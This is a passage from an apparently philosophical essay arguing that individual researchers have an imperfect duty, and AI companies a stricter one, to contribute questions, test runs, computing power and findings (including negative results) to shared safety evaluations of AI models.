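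They answer that any unvaccinated person might be the one who infects somebody else. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, on average one in a thousand unvaccinated people will infect someone, who will certainly notice. This is a good reply, but it relies on the expected effect of one person's choice, so C10 is no longer needed. The same is true of the test question that might prevent the release of a dangerous model.

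Giubilini and colleagues also argue from fairness that if a community ought to achieve herd immunity, each member should bear a fair share of the burden unless it would be unusually heavy for them. This argument applies less easily to research. One vaccination is much like another, but an expert may write a question in ten minutes that a beginner could not write in a week. Comparing the time people give would be fairer than comparing the number of items they produce. A researcher whose time does more good in one shared pool need not give equal time to every other.

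The most defensible conclusion seems to be that an individual researcher has an *imperfect* duty of this kind. Someone who regularly uses shared tests, records and computers should give a reasonable amount of time or money to shared work. He may choose where to contribute, but should usually choose a pool in which his contribution will make the most difference. He may ignore a particular call for questions, but he acts wrongly if he always leaves the work to other people. Nefsky's condition still applies, because he can't do his fair share by submitting something useless.

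The duty is stricter when a researcher discovers a serious failure that nobody else has seen. He can report it in an hour, and others might not find it for months, so he can't excuse himself by pointing to the thousands of tests other people have run.

### Why a laboratory owes more

Few of these doubts apply to a large AI company. If it supplied 500 of a test's 1,000 questions and then withdrew them, the standard error would rise from 1.58 points to 2.24. If it added 50,000 runs to the 10,000 that other people had already made in search of the failure, the chance that somebody would see it would rise from 63 per cent to more than 99. The company can also buy a whole machine for a shared cluster, so its donation does not have to be the one that happens to complete a purchase.

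The company could try to make its share look negligible by dividing it among its employees. If 500 employees would each have written one question, each can truthfully say that their question would have changed the standard error very little. But whoever decides for all 500 can't say this about the questions together. Similarly, the torturer in the Bad Old Days could say that each turn of the switch made no perceptible difference, but he couldn't say this about all thousand turns together.

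A laboratory may also have information that nobody else can supply. As Ploug explains, the philosopher Patricia Greenspan limits the strict duty of rescue to people who come across an emergency when no one else is available to help. An expert who could contribute a test question is seldom in that position, because another expert could write a similar one, but a company whose staff have seen a dangerous failure in an unreleased model may well be. So even someone who thinks individual researchers owe nothing in particular to shared resources could accept that the company must report the failure.

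A company should often report searches that found nothing, too. Schaefer and colleagues point out that a negative result is not a public good while it remains unpublished. If a company makes 100,000 runs and doesn't publish the results, outsiders may spend time and computing power on a search with almost nothing left to find. If it publishes how many runs it made and how it made them, outsiders can look for something else.

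The company has a reason to contribute beyond generosity because, like the driver with the worn-out converter, it is responsible for the thing that may do the damage. An outside researcher who declines to write a test question fails to help, but a company that releases a model without adequate testing exposes other people to a risk it created. It can't meet that responsibility by donating to an unrelated cause, even if the donation would do more good than another test.

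But a large contribution can do more damage than a small one. Suppose a company writes half of a test's questions, and its own model scores ten points higher on them than on the questions outsiders wrote. The model's overall score will be five points higher than its score on the outsiders' questions, a gap more than three times the standard error. This could happen without any intention to cheat, because the company's staff test for problems they have already tried to fix. The company can avoid this by letting outsiders write all the questions and instead contributing money, computing power and the findings of its own tests.
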